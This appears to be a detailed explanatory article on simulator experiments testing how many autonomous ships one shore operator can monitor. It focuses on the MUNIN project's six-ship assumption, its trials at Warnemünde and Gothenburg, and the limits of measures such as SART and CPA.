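# Simulator experiments with one shore operator monitoring several autonomous ships

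## What a shore operator does and how a trial measures it

An autonomous ship has systems that can steer it, keep it on a planned route and, in most designs, avoid other traffic without anyone at the controls. Nearly every plan for such ships still includes a shore operator, who watches the ship from a shore control centre (many sources write "remote operations centre", or ROC) and steps in when the automation cannot handle a situation. A ship on an empty ocean needs attention only now and then, so planners have assumed that one shore operator can monitor several at once; MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, envisaged six. The ship count is the number of ships one operator is responsible for at the same time. Since 2014, researchers have tried to find out how high it can safely go, mostly by having people monitor simulated ships and making something go wrong.

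The answer has begun to matter outside the laboratory because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, has adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) reported. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and is voluntary for now. The master stays responsible for the ship at all times, on board or not, according to *New international framework to regulate MASS*, a notice from IFSMA, the international shipmasters' federation. A binding version is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

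### The job

Arholm (2019) ran an experiment at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, reported in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, and gave participants a job description in four phases. The operator first supervises the safety of the ships. On spotting a possible incident, the operator assesses it and chooses a strategy. If the strategy requires manual action, the operator carries it out, then checks whether it worked and returns to the assessment if it did not.

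The operator's work at the desk depends on the design. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes the MUNIN workstation, which has six dashboards, one per ship, beside an electronic sea chart, a weather chart and a display of the ship's motion. Each dashboard has nine panels, each with a coloured flag. Green means normal, yellow marks something that deserves attention but may not need action, and red marks a critical fault that the operator must investigate and correct at once. The operator clicks down through layers of information to find the cause, then either deals with it from the desk or asks a supervisor to bring in a captain or an engineer. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) adds the more routine duties of planning the voyage, uploading it to the ship, changing it under way and answering radio calls from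 other vessels.

A shore operator can monitor a ship or control it directly. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, placed the monitoring operator in a "supervisory loop", where the automation has control and the human reads the screens. An operator who takes control moves into the "control loop", and the machinery on board then only executes commands. There are also intermediate levels of control. In the MARIN simulator, for example, participants could leave a ship on its route, give it a new course and speed, or work the rudder and engine themselves.

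The distinction affects how many ships one operator can handle. A person can loosely monitor six ships but can carefully steer only one, and nobody is watching the other five in the meantime. Porathe therefore expected operators to have fewer ships in complicated waters, and probably only one during mooring.

Control can pass to the operator in two ways, and Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, gave each a name. In a handover, the automation detects a critical event and passes control to the operator. In a takeover, the operator detects the event and takes control unprompted. Suppose a small ferry stops to let a boat pass, and by stopping comes to lie in the path of another boat. If the ferry's system registers the second boat and sends an alert, the operator receives a handover. If it does not,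 only the operator's own watchfulness stands between the ferry and a collision. (Cheng and colleagues use "takeover" for both cases and record separately whether a warning came.)

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with navigators on two partly automated Norwegian ferries, who described their role on the bridge as "backup", taking over when needed. Porathe argued that an officer who has followed a situation from the bridge may be ready to act within seconds, but that a shore operator who has been busy with another ship more likely needs minutes. Human-factors researchers call such an operator "out of the loop", and much of what the trials measure is how long it takes to get back in and how difficult it is.

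### The measures

The simplest measure is detection, which is whether the operator noticed a hazard, such as a fishing boat appearing on the chart close to one of the ships. Detection can be hard to establish. Cheng and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed the danger and had them describe it. This method relies on participants' memory and on their honesty, even when they may have just had a collision. Man and colleagues reviewed video recordings and found that an operator had missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Even a reliable record of detection doesn't show whether the operator understood what the fishing boat was about to do or did anything about it.

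Reaction time runs from the start of an incident to the operator's first response, but researchers define these two points separately for each study. Cheng and colleagues started the clock when the other boat left its berth on a collision course and stopped it when the participant switched the ferry to manual control. Depending on the version of the test, the collision would happen 20 or 60 seconds after the boat left. A reaction time of 25 seconds would therefore be too late in the first version but leave 35 seconds to avoid the collision in the second.

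A quick reaction is also not always a good one. Arholm had told participants that the ships would keep one nautical mile away from others by themselves. When a manned vessel approached head-on, eleven of the thirteen participants took manual control before they could see that happen. Some of them may have reacted quickly out of vigilance, but some of that speed surely came from doubt about the automation, and reaction times alone cannot distinguish the two.

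The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance between two ships as they pass. A cargo ship that clears a fishing boat by half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) gets a better safety score than one that clears it by a tenth of a nautical mile. Arholm treated a larger CPA as safer sailing because there was no agreed standard for good work by a shore operator. Cheng and colleagues used much smaller vessels and set the minimum safe distance at the combined length of the two boats, which was 15.4 metres for an 8.4-metre ferry and a 7-metre boat.

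CPA has the advantage of recording what the ships did rather than the operator's opinion. However, it depends on where the ships started, and Arholm had to correct for that statistically. A needlessly wide detour also scores well, even if it breaks the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. When an operator monitors several ships, the score covers only the ship in the staged incident, so it does not change if another ship runs aground meanwhile.

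Workload is the mental effort a task demands. It is usually measured with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. Arholm's participants filled in a version with scores from 1 to 5 after every session. An operator who watched one ship cross a calm sea might rate mental demand at 1, while one who dealt with a failed rudder on one ship while five others kept sailing might rate it at 4. Each rating covers the whole session, so twenty-five dull minutes and five frantic ones produce a single middling score. A low score isn't necessarily good, because an operator with too little to do gets bored and can also miss things.

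Situation awareness is the hardest of these to define. Trials generally follow the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. An operator can reach the first two levels and still fail at the third. Arholm illustrated the levels with a sea chart. At the perception level, the operator sees the dots on the chart. At the comprehension level, the operator knows that the dots are real vessels in a particular stretch of water. At the projection level, the operator foresees that one of them will cross from starboard and that the autonomous ship has to give way.

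One way to test an operator's situation awareness is to freeze the simulation and ask where everything is. MARIN had found that too intrusive in earlier studies, and Arholm worried that the questions would sharpen participants' attention. The common alternative is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, in which operators rate their own awareness. Arholm adapted four questions from SART, which covered whether participants could keep track of the other vessels during the incident, how complicated the session was, how much mental capacity they had to spare and how much time they felt they had. A participant who found the session easy and felt unhurried would score as highly aware. None of the questions tests whether the participant knew where the ships were, and at least two could be mistaken for workload questions.

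So an operator can feel aware and still react late, for example by being confident about five ships while the sixth has been drifting off course for a minute. This is consistent with Arholm's data, in which participants who rated their awareness higher also rated their performance higher, but awareness ratings had no significant relation to CPA. With thirteen participants, the test would miss anything but a strong relation, so the result does not prove that feeling aware is worthless, but it is reason enough not to accept a SART score as evidence of safety. Reaction time was a better indicator, since participants who reacted sooner kept more distance in the incident that left the least time to respond.

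### Comparing one ship count with another

To measure the effect of a higher ship count, a trial has to compare it with a lower one. Researchers can assign different counts to different people, which psychologists call a between-subjects design. Arholm did this, with four participants watching one ship, four watching three and five watching six. Each participant works at only one count, so nobody can learn from an earlier round at another. The weakness is that one unusually sharp navigator in a group of four shifts the group's average a good deal, and researchers may mistake that shift for an effect of the ship count.

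The alternative is a within-subjects design, in which each participant works with every number of ships and is compared with themselves. However, participants learn and tire as they go. Someone who has seen a fishing boat appear on the chart while monitoring one ship will expect it when monitoring six. Researchers therefore vary the order of the ship counts and the incidents, which spreads the effect of practice across the conditions but doesn't remove it.

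A factorial design varies several factors at once. Veitch and colleagues varied five, each with two settings: gamers or trained navigators, 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring beforehand, one vessel or three, 20 or 60 seconds to act, and a decision-support system present or absent. This gives 32 possible combinations. Every session contributes to the estimate for every factor, and the researchers can also see whether one factor changes the effect of another, for instance whether monitoring three vessels worsens performance more when there are only 20 seconds to act. But with 32 participants across 32 combinations, the estimate of each combined effect rests on few sessions.

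Any of these designs can suffer from a confound, something that changes along with the number of ships and whose effect can't be separated from theirs. The experiment that Veitch and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both analysed had this problem. In the easier condition, the operator supervised one ferry in traffic of fewer than ten boats. In the harder one, there were three ferries and fifteen boats. If people do worse in the harder condition, the reason may be the extra ferries, the extra boats, or both. Assigning participants at random does not help, because the ferries and the boats always increase together. Cheng and colleagues' name for this factor, "task complexity", is more careful than Veitch and colleagues' "number of vessels".

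Some trials make no comparison. In a quasi-experiment, researchers stage the events but do not assign people at random to different conditions, and the weakest form has only one condition. The MUNIN trial that Man and colleagues reported had five participants, and the operator's workstation was built for six ships throughout. The trial could show that an operator with six ships may miss an alarm, but not whether the same operator would have caught it with three.

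### Two meanings of "more ships"

Even a clean comparison leaves it unclear exactly what increased. Suppose every ship has 0.5 incidents an hour that need a human. An operator with one ship then faces an incident every two hours, and an operator with six faces three an hour. If each incident takes ten minutes to resolve, the time spent intervening grows from 5 minutes an hour to 30.

The incidents also begin to collide with one another. Assume that they strike independently of each other. While the operator spends ten minutes (a sixth of an hour) on one ship, the chance that at least one of the other *n* − 1 ships produces an incident is

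1 − e^(−0.5 × (*n* − 1) / 6)

which comes to about 15 per cent for three ships and 34 per cent for six. With three ships, an overlap happens roughly once in four hours; with six, about once an hour. Doubling the ship count has more than quadrupled the overlaps. The figures are invented, and real incidents would probably bunch more than this, since one storm or one crowded strait can trouble several ships together.

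If the experimenter instead stages exactly one incident per session, whatever the ship count, an operator with six ships has more places to look and is more likely to be looking at the wrong one when the trouble starts. A trial of this design can measure that difficulty, but the number of incidents does not rise with the number of ships, and no two incidents ever coincide. Arholm's experiment worked this way. Each of the three incident sessions lasted half an hour and contained one planned incident, whether the participant had one ship or six. Counted per ship, that is two incidents an hour in the one-ship group and one every three hours in the six-ship group, which is equivalent to making the ships in the larger fleet six times as dependable.

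If operators reacted as quickly with six ships as with fewer, what that showed would therefore depend on the trial's design. In a trial where the number of incidents rises with the number of ships, it would suggest that operators can cope with the queue. In a trial with one staged incident per session, it would suggest that they can find a single problem among six ships, but it would be very little evidence of how they would cope if a rudder failed on one ship while another was closing on a fishing boat.

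## How MUNIN arrived at six ships per operator, 2012 to 2014

MUNIN seems to have based its figure of six ships per operator on the time needed to check each ship. An operator would spend about ten minutes on each, which allows six checks an hour. The project adopted the number before testing any operators, and its presentations listed it under "Assumptions".

MUNIN stands for Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks, and is also the name of one of the god Odin's ravens, which brought him news of the world. The project ran from September 2012 to August 2015 with eight partners and 2.9 million euros of funding, according to *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014), a presentation by a research director at one of the partners. Fraunhofer CML, a German research centre for maritime logistics, coordinated the work, and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg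 handled the shore control centre.

### A ship without a crew in mid-ocean

The project based its plans on a Handymax dry bulk carrier about 200 metres long. Such ships make long, uninterrupted ocean voyages with low-risk cargo, and their owners can save a lot of fuel by running them slowly. But slow sailing makes voyages longer, which raises crew costs and keeps sailors away from home. Burmeister, Bruhn and colleagues argued in *Can unmanned ships improve navigational safety?* (2014) that an unmanned ship would remove these drawbacks.

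Under the MUNIN concept, a crew takes the ship out of port and disembarks once the ship reaches open sea. The ship then follows its voyage plan alone, reports its status to shore at intervals, and may adjust its course or speed within set limits to avoid traffic. If it meets a situation it cannot handle, it alerts the shore, and a person there takes remote control. If the communication link fails, it switches to a pre-programmed safe behaviour. Another crew boards near the destination and takes the ship into port. The six ships on an operator's screens would therefore all be in open water, where there is usually least to monitor.

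*Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* (Porathe, 2014), a conference paper from May of that year, placed this concept between two extremes. At one extreme, the owner gives the ship a destination and an arrival time, and the ship contacts the owner only if it has a problem. At the other, the whole bridge moves ashore, with an officer and a lookout for every ship and a satellite link carrying everything they would have seen on board. The second design saves no watchkeepers, and the link is expensive. Porathe's slides from April 2014, *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, gave a figure of 120,000 US dollars a month for it. A MUNIN ship would instead send a very short message every four seconds and a long one every 15 to 60 minutes. The May paper called it a "hypothesis" that one operator could safely monitor several ships this way.

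### What the operator would see

The operator's workstation has six displays, but not one for each ship. *Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015), the project's closing report on the control centre, describes a radar screen, a conning display (which shows how the ship is moving and steering) and an overview of all six ships, in addition to the dashboards and charts already described. The operator cycles through the six dashboards. In Porathe's April sketch of the desk, the detailed screens all show ship 5, and the other ships appear only in the overview.

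The nine panels on each dashboard cover the voyage, sailing, observations, safety and emergencies, security, cargo and stability, technical systems, the shore control centre, and administration. The sailing panel includes the ship's position, heading, speed and rudder angle, and whether the ship is inside the moving box on the chart that marks its planned position. A panel's flag turns from green to yellow or red when a value crosses a preset limit and the ship can't correct the problem itself. A larger "top flag" shows the most serious colour on the dashboard, so the operator can quickly see which ship needs attention. A ring around the top flag shows whether the ship is sailing autonomously, under remote control, under manual control on board, or in its fail-to-safe mode.

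Six ships have 54 panel flags and six top flags, nearly all green on a normal day. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships*, Ottesen liked the flags as a basis for further design but objected to the green because a bright colour draws the eye to panels that need no attention.

A more serious limitation is that the flags show only what the ship's own systems have noticed. If the sensors on ship 2 miss a fishing boat while the operator is studying ship 5, no flag changes, and the detailed chart shows a different stretch of ocean. The operator can therefore receive a handover from any of the six ships but is likely to manage a takeover only on the one being checked. Porathe warned in the May paper that people who expect an automatic system to look for deviations tend to stop looking themselves.

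To decide what the panels should contain, the Chalmers researchers held a focus group with six nautical officers who worked in the university's maritime education, which produced a list of 145 information items. Arholm's later thesis gives 165 and credits the figure to *Situation awareness in remote control centres for unmanned ships* (Porathe, Prison and Man, February 2014). But Porathe gave 145 for the same focus group that April and again in later slides, *Människan och de autonoma skeppen*, and MacKinnon and colleagues also give 145. The figure of 165 is probably a mistake, although the researchers may have shortened an earlier list.

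### Two versions of the hour

The clearest account of why MUNIN chose six ships is a recollection in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022), which attributes the number to a procedure called "active monitoring". The operator would spend ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship, look over some key parameters, and move on to the next. Visiting each ship once an hour was meant to keep the operator in the loop.

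Six visits of ten minutes fill the hour. Porathe joked that he would now say five ships, followed by ten minutes for coffee. With six, every radio call and every change to a voyage plan has to come out of some ship's ten minutes. If the operator spends twenty extra minutes on a failing fuel pump, two other ships miss their visits or the whole round runs twenty minutes late.

Ten minutes is also too short to check all 145 items, since it allows about four seconds for each. The operator can look at the key parameters but has to trust the flags for the rest.

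Arholm gave a different version, in which the operator actively monitors each ship for five minutes and then passively watches all six for thirty. This also fills an hour and includes one visit to each ship, but it does not explain why the number is six. At five minutes a visit, an operator could monitor eight ships and still have twenty minutes for passive watching, or twelve ships with no time left over. Six is the limit only if half the hour has already been set aside for passive watching, whereas in Porathe's version six is the most that will fit in the hour.

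The project's main published accounts give no reason to prefer either version. MacKinnon and colleagues made six ships their "main hypothesis" without giving any figures in minutes, an omission Arholm also noticed. Rødseth's and Porathe's slides from 2014 both list one operator per six vessels, again without a calculation. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, reports only that the project "supposed" six ships per operator.

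Both versions can be traced to people who worked on MUNIN. Porathe was responsible for designing the control centre. Arholm credits the five-minute version to *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* by Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), and Man also co-wrote the final report on the centre. Porathe's version better explains where the number came from, because it is the only one that gives six. However, he published it about eight years after the slides, and the routine may well have changed in that time.

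Two months after Rødseth presented slides giving six ships per operator, Porathe's May 2014 paper described the number as still "to be determined" and said that much would depend on the design of the screens.

### A centre for a hundred ships

Cost mattered mainly through its effect on the size of the centre. Porathe recalled that a cost-benefit analysis had supported a large centre, with about 100 ships and three control rooms. The 2014 slides divide the fleet into groups of 30 ships. Each group has five operators with six ships each, plus a relief operator, a supervisor, a captain and an engineer. It also has a "situation room", a copy of a ship's bridge from which a team can steer one ship directly. Three groups make 90 ships, so Porathe's figure of 100 is rounded.

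That is nine people on watch for thirty ships. If each operator had three ships instead of six and the other posts stayed the same, the group would need fourteen people. With one ship each, it would need thirty-four, which is more than one person per ship before counting the other shifts. The project's financial case rested partly on saving on personnel. In its base scenario, the unmanned bulk carrier was worth 7 million US dollars more than a conventional one over 25 years, partly because it used less fuel. Although that figure doesn't show that six ships per operator is safe, it helps explain why a lower number would have been unwelcome.

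The additional staff were there for cases an operator could not handle alone. The supervisor would shift work between operators. The captain would be legally responsible, as on an ordinary ship. When a ship needed precise steering, the captain and the operator would go to the situation room together. The relief operator had a workstation for six ships and could presumably take over the operator's other five. But there was only one relief operator, one captain and one situation room for every thirty ships, so each group could fully deal with only one serious problem at a time.

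Whether that is enough depends on how often ships need help. MUNIN assumed that unplanned assistance would be needed only once per 1,000 hours. If that means 1,000 hours of sailing by one ship, an operator with six ships would get a request about every 167 hours, or roughly once every 21 eight-hour shifts. With thirty ships, a request would come about every 33 hours. Requests would then rarely coincide, and the operator would spend almost all the time monitoring, which may be why the designers based the limit on the checking routine rather than the number of incidents.

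If the ships needed help ten times as often, each group would have a request about every three hours and twenty minutes, and one captain might not be enough. The project had no unmanned bulk carrier at sea to measure the real rate, so the rate was an untested assumption in the staffing plan, as was the figure of six ships. Requests for help would also be in addition to planned work, such as releasing a ship to sail alone, taking back control before port, and talking to other vessels.

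### Fewer ships in busier water

One operator would monitor six ships only in the open ocean with very little traffic, and the number would fall as traffic and other constraints increased. Porathe cited a 2013 conference paper for this condition, so it seems to have been part of the plan from early on. He didn't specify how much the number would fall for a given amount of traffic, so a centre manager would still have had to decide whether to assign an operator five ships or two in a moderately busy sea lane. By 2022 he thought the number should vary with the weather, the traffic, the condition of the ships, and the operator's expertise and workload.

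The April 2014 slides already listed two dangers of monitoring several ships. More than one might need attention at the same moment, and the operator might confuse them, acting on one ship according to what was true of another. Porathe called the second danger a "carry over effect". This mistake would be easy to make with six similar bulk carriers on identical dashboards, and on a ten-minute rota the operator changes ships six times an hour.

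Ottesen, who drew heavily on MUNIN's work, wrote of an aim to operate as many as ten ships at once. He thought this would challenge human limits, but gave no calculation for the figure. On MUNIN's rota, ten ships would mean either cutting each visit to six minutes or leaving an hour and a half between visits to each ship. The later paper *Unmanned autonomous vessels and the necessity of human-centred design* describes operators observing up to eight ships and attributes this partly to the MUNIN paper of February 2014, although MUNIN's slides from that spring give six.

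Later Scandinavian projects did not agree on a number either. In *Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre*, Barthelsson and Sagefjord (2017) compared MUNIN with two of them, ReVolt and AAWA. ReVolt, a concept for short coastal voyages, had no operators monitoring the ships, with remote control only as a backup. AAWA gave each operator "a few ships".

MUNIN intended to test its figure of six ships per operator. Porathe's April slides list several things to evaluate, including situation awareness with one vessel and with six, workload, and the time an operator needs to get back into the loop. The first trials took place that September.

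## The MUNIN trials at Warnemünde and Gothenburg, 2014 and 2015

MUNIN tested its shore control centre in three sessions. The first two, on 2–3 September 2014 and 18–20 February 2015, took place at a ship-simulation centre in Warnemünde, on Germany's Baltic coast. The third, which was not in the original plan, took place at Chalmers in Gothenburg on 19–21 May 2015. The operator's workstation showed six ships in every session. The researchers staged one problem on one ship at Warnemünde, and several problems at once in Gothenburg.

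MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) wrote in *D8.8 Final Report Shore Control Centre* that the aim at Warnemünde was to find out whether one person could use the workstation to manage a single event on a single ship. The project's main hypothesis was that one person could handle six ships at once, which is a much harder task. The other five ships were on the screens, but the researchers had planned no events for them.

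### One problem on one ship

Two of the Warnemünde scenarios were set in the open sea. In one, the unmanned ship had to give way to another vessel and did so by itself. The operator only had to watch until the two were clear. In the other, the approaching vessel broke the COLREGs and a red flag appeared. The operator was supposed to assess the situation with the supervisor and take remote control if necessary.

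Two more scenarios began with a yellow flag for an engine fault, such as a failed injection pump. The operator acknowledged the alarm and called in the team, the engineer diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, and the captain decided what to do. The last two scenarios took place near port, one after the other. The operator helped the captain plan a meeting with the boarding crew, the captain steered the ship through a channel from the situation room, and the crew boarded and took over.

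These scenarios mostly test whether a team ashore can work together to handle one ship. When an engine develops a fault, the operator has to notice a yellow flag and call the right people. An operator monitoring a single ship would do much the same, but would not have to find the flag among 53 others.

Man and colleagues reported one of the trials in detail in their 2015 paper. That trial lasted two days, so it was probably the September session; the February one took three. The participants were four male master mariners and a female ship's engineer, aged 28 to 49, who had spent between 3 and 18 years at sea. The mariners had worked as deck officers for five years on average, and all had used ship simulators before. Each participant had about two hours to learn the new job, including half an hour on everyone's duties and about an hour of instruction and practice at the workstation.

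Participants went through five scenarios in a fixed order: two engine faults, a collision risk, heavy weather, and an approach to port with a crew change. In the heavy-weather scenario, a yellow flag changed to red, and the software that should have found a better route failed.

The mariners took turns as operator and captain. One was operator twice and the other three once each, while the engineer worked only on the engine faults. Each scenario therefore had a single operator, and the trial's only evidence on how an operator handles a vessel that breaks the rules came from one man on one occasion. The operators had also had different amounts of practice. The operator for the approach to port had already been captain twice, whereas the operator for the first engine fault had only had the training. If one scenario went worse than another, the cause could be the scenario itself, the operator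 or how much practice he had had.

A member of the project played the supervisor. Man and colleagues explained that this kept the scenarios from straying too far from their purpose, and that the supervisor was to avoid influencing the participants unnecessarily. But the supervisor also brings in the captain or engineer, and in the trial the supervisor knew what was about to go wrong and had only one operator to look after, instead of the five planned for a full centre. The trial therefore probably made help look easier to get than it would be in practice.

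### Missed alarms and a late call

Man and colleagues filmed the scenarios, asked participants to think aloud, and interviewed them after each one. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. This method is good for finding unexpected kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. The paper contains no reaction times and no count of the alarms the operators caught.

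Sometimes no alarm appeared when one should have. Other alarms appeared without a sound, and the operators almost overlooked them. One participant thought they would probably miss any silent alarm. The video showed that the operator who did miss one had his attention fixed on part of the display while handling several tasks, which Man and colleagues called "vision tunneling".

Some alarms also came too late because the researchers had chosen poor limits for triggering some of the flags. One participant complained that the alarm had not given them "a proper time to react". Man and colleagues argued that limits suited to a ship's bridge do not necessarily suit a control centre, where the operator needs more time to understand the situation. They wanted alarms to show a trend as well as a colour. A flag showing that the distance to another vessel has been shrinking for ten minutes is more useful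 than one that only turns red when the vessel is already close.

Silent alarms and badly chosen limits are faults of the prototype that a designer could fix without changing the number of ships. The alarm missed because of multitasking seems more relevant to the number of ships, because more ships mean more screens and tasks. However, each staged problem concerned only one ship, so the competing tasks presumably came from that ship too. An operator monitoring only that ship might have missed the same alarm.

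The operators also differed in how soon they asked for help. When an engine failed, a deck officer soon realised that he lacked the expertise and asked for the engineer. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could solve the problem himself and admitted afterwards, "I called the captain late". No rule required him to call at any particular point. The captain then had to make the final decision about a situation he had not been following and could learn about only from the operator and the shared screens. Man and colleagues concluded that the captain had become the weakest link in the team. One participant said that "the system creates panic".

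The plan to give each operator six ships relied on colleagues to take over any serious problem. But an experienced navigator is likely to want to solve a navigation problem alone, and while he tries, nobody is checking his other ships. The trial did not show what effect that delay would have, because no events were planned for the other five ships. It suggests that a control centre needs a firm rule for when to call the captain, such as a minimum distance or a time limit.

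The operators had difficulty partly because they had little sense of what was happening at sea. They could not feel the waves or hear the engines, and they wanted cameras and microphones on board to verify the alarms. One said that things happened fast but that he had no "sense of the urgency". Others could use the display to anticipate problems to some extent, and felt that a yellow flag was going to turn red. Even so, Man and colleagues found that the participants generally struggled to judge how critical a situation was and how it would develop.

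*Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology* (Man, 2019), a doctoral thesis that covers both MUNIN papers, added a danger that does depend on having several ships. An operator who often switched between ships could mix them up, a problem Porathe had listed before the trials as the "carry over effect". This risk is plausible, but Man gave no figure for how often it occurred and no case in which an operator sent a command to the wrong ship.

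Man and colleagues acknowledged that some software was unfinished and that glitches had affected the team's performance. They also had few participants and little time to train them. A second session at Warnemünde in February was a chance to improve on the first, but MacKinnon and colleagues did not report its results separately. Their list of scenarios omits the heavy weather and adds the encounter in which the ship gives way by itself, so the researchers may have changed the programme between sessions.

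### The pressure test

One of the project's narrower hypotheses was that an operator monitoring six ships could stay in control, know what was going on and avoid being overloaded "even if two events occur at the same time". The Warnemünde scenarios could not test this because each was built around a single event. The researchers therefore added the session at Chalmers, which they called a pressure test.

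The experiment had six scenarios. Two used several yellow flags, two used several red flags, and two used both colours. In one scenario of each pair, all the flags belonged to one ship, and in the other they were spread over two. The alarms included "ghost" alarms and alarms about ships deviating from their plans and unidentified objects. Participants also had to deal with distractions such as radio calls from shore, and to decide for themselves what to handle first.

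If an operator has two red flags on ship 2, the ship's chart and dashboard are already open for the second one, and what the operator learns about one problem may help with the other. If the second red flag is on ship 5 instead, the operator has to leave ship 2, find out where ship 5 is and what surrounds it, and then remember where things stood on ship 2. These extra steps are part of the added work of monitoring more than one ship. MacKinnon and colleagues could have estimated that added work by comparing the scenarios in each pair, even though the ship count stayed at six.

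The researchers intended to analyse the sequence of events over time and measure workload, as well as use a questionnaire. But the final report doesn't give response times, workload scores or the number of participants, and it doesn't compare having one ship in trouble with having two. It includes a chart of SART ratings, without a breakdown by scenario, and a short account of the debriefings.

The researchers used all ten of SART's dimensions, which include how complicated the situation is, how familiar it is, and how hard the operator has to concentrate. Participants rated concentration highest and variability (how many things were changing) lowest, with familiarity also fairly high. MacKinnon and colleagues took this to mean that handling parallel events demanded more attention, but that participants did not feel there were too many disturbances and had quickly learned to deal with the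 alarms. In the debriefings, participants said they used their experience at sea to set priorities and keep the situation manageable. The researchers judged that participants had generally "performed well in solving the parallel tasks".

The ratings support that conclusion less well than they seem to. In the usual way of scoring SART, the operator's awareness is

understanding − (demand − supply)

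where demand is what the situation asks of the operator's attention and supply is the attention the operator has to give. Concentration counts as supply and variability as demand, so a high rating for the first and a low rating for the second both push the total up. Yet somebody who has to concentrate as hard as possible to keep up with the alarms may be close to the limit, and may not be able to continue for an eight-hour shift. The low rating for variability is ambiguous as well. Perhaps the participants coped so well that the scenarios seemed calm, or perhaps the scenarios were not very demanding. Response times and missed alarms would have helped to settle which it was.

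MacKinnon and colleagues warned that events more complex than those in the pressure test might still overload an operator. They asked for further tests of strain, bottlenecks and "cognitive tunnelling", the narrowing of attention that had already caused a missed alarm.

They also had little time for the analysis. The report was due on 31 March 2015, seven weeks before the pressure test. Its revision history shows that Man added the information about the test on 31 August, the last day of the project, and the team submitted the report on 15 September.

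### Six operators and the same alarms

The 2018 paper by Man and colleagues gives a fuller account of such a test, in which six participants monitored simulated unmanned cargo ships from a workstation built on top of an ordinary ship's bridge system. According to the thesis, which describes the method in more detail, the participants were all men and each monitored six ships. Over three days, they all went through the same four scenarios in random order. Each scenario took 20 to 30 minutes and was followed by a half-hour debriefing.

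The participants' main task was to avoid collisions by finding and identifying other traffic on radar and AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. As secondary tasks, they had to work out quickly whether an alarm was false and, if it was not, recommend a repair or a change of navigation. The researchers triggered the collision alarms themselves by lighting up a panel at a time they had chosen in advance. This is called the Wizard of Oz technique, because a hidden person plays the part of the machine. It let the researchers give every participant the same problem at the same point, which had not been possible in the earlier trial, with one operator per scenario.

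Man observed that a participant could get "trapped" in one alarm and fail to notice a new one. The operator had to diagnose a problem on one ship while watching for critical alarms on the others, and the diagnosis left less attention for scanning the screens. The alarms were still silent, although participants in the earlier trial had complained about this, and Man thought the silence might have contributed. It is hard to know how many of the misses a buzzer would have prevented. It would have alerted the operator to a new alarm, but the operator would still have had to decide whether to leave the first problem.

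When the system reported an unknown object at sea, the participants also became confused and responded with different manoeuvres. Man connected this with the lack of rules for unmanned ships, since the COLREGs were written for vessels with people on board. The 2018 paper also reports slow decisions and automation bias, the tendency to trust what the automation reports without checking it. It found that operators missed the physical feel of a ship, as they had in the earlier trial.

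No ships collided in either trial, although Man compared the safety of the outcome to rolling dice. The arithmetic supports this caution. Six participants with four scenarios each make 24 runs. If every run had a collision probability *p*, the chance of getting through all of them without a collision would be

(1 − *p*)^24

which is still about 5 per cent when *p* is 12 per cent. In other words, 24 clean runs cannot rule out a collision risk of more than one in ten for incidents like these. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the runs came from only six people and one careless navigator would affect four of them. This is not a forecast of collisions at sea, where such incidents would be much rarer, but it shows how little the absence of a collision can prove in so small a trial.

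The scenarios were also too short to test the hourly round that the figure of six seems to be based on. At ten minutes per ship, an operator would reach only two or three of the six ships before the scenario ended. The trial could show how operators dealt with a burst of alarms, but not whether they could keep up the round for a whole shift or would still be paying attention in the sixth hour.

The data probably come from the pressure test of May 2015 rather than from a new experiment. Chalmers's record of the paper lists it under MUNIN's funding, which ended that August, and the final report mentions no session after May. Both accounts describe three days, six ships, simultaneous alarms, false alarms, unidentified objects, secondary tasks and a questionnaire based on SART.

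The main discrepancy is that the final report lists six scenarios and the thesis only four. Man did not date the experiment or identify it with the pressure test. A shortage of time could explain the difference in scenarios. Man wrote that each participant needed five hours, including training, so six participants would have taken thirty hours, or ten hours a day if they shared one workstation. Two more scenarios per participant would have added ten to twelve hours in total. The researchers may have planned six scenarios and run four, or run all six and published four.

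If the sessions were the same, the 2018 paper is a later and more critical analysis of the trial that had encouraged MacKinnon and colleagues, not independent evidence about six ships. The two accounts are compatible, because participants can feel that they have set sensible priorities and still overlook an alarm. Man noted the standard criticism of SART that people with poor situation awareness do not necessarily know it. An operator who never saw the second red flag, for example, has no reason to rate their own awareness as low.

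### The verdict on six ships

MacKinnon and colleagues divided the main hypothesis about the workstation into five narrower ones and reached a conclusion on each. They separately tested the equipment for precise remote steering.

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Under normal conditions, operators can set a ship sailing autonomously and have its crew disembark | Not declined |
| One operator can monitor six ships even if two events coincide | Inconclusive due to limited data analysis (provisionally not declined) |
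| An operator has time to take direct control and avoid another vessel, for example at 4 nautical miles | Not declined |
| An operator can deal with an engine fault and change the voyage plan | Not declined |
| Under normal conditions, an operator can bring a crew on board and prepare the ship for manual control | Not declined |
| An operator in the situation room can foresee the ship's track and manoeuvre it safely and exactly | Declined |

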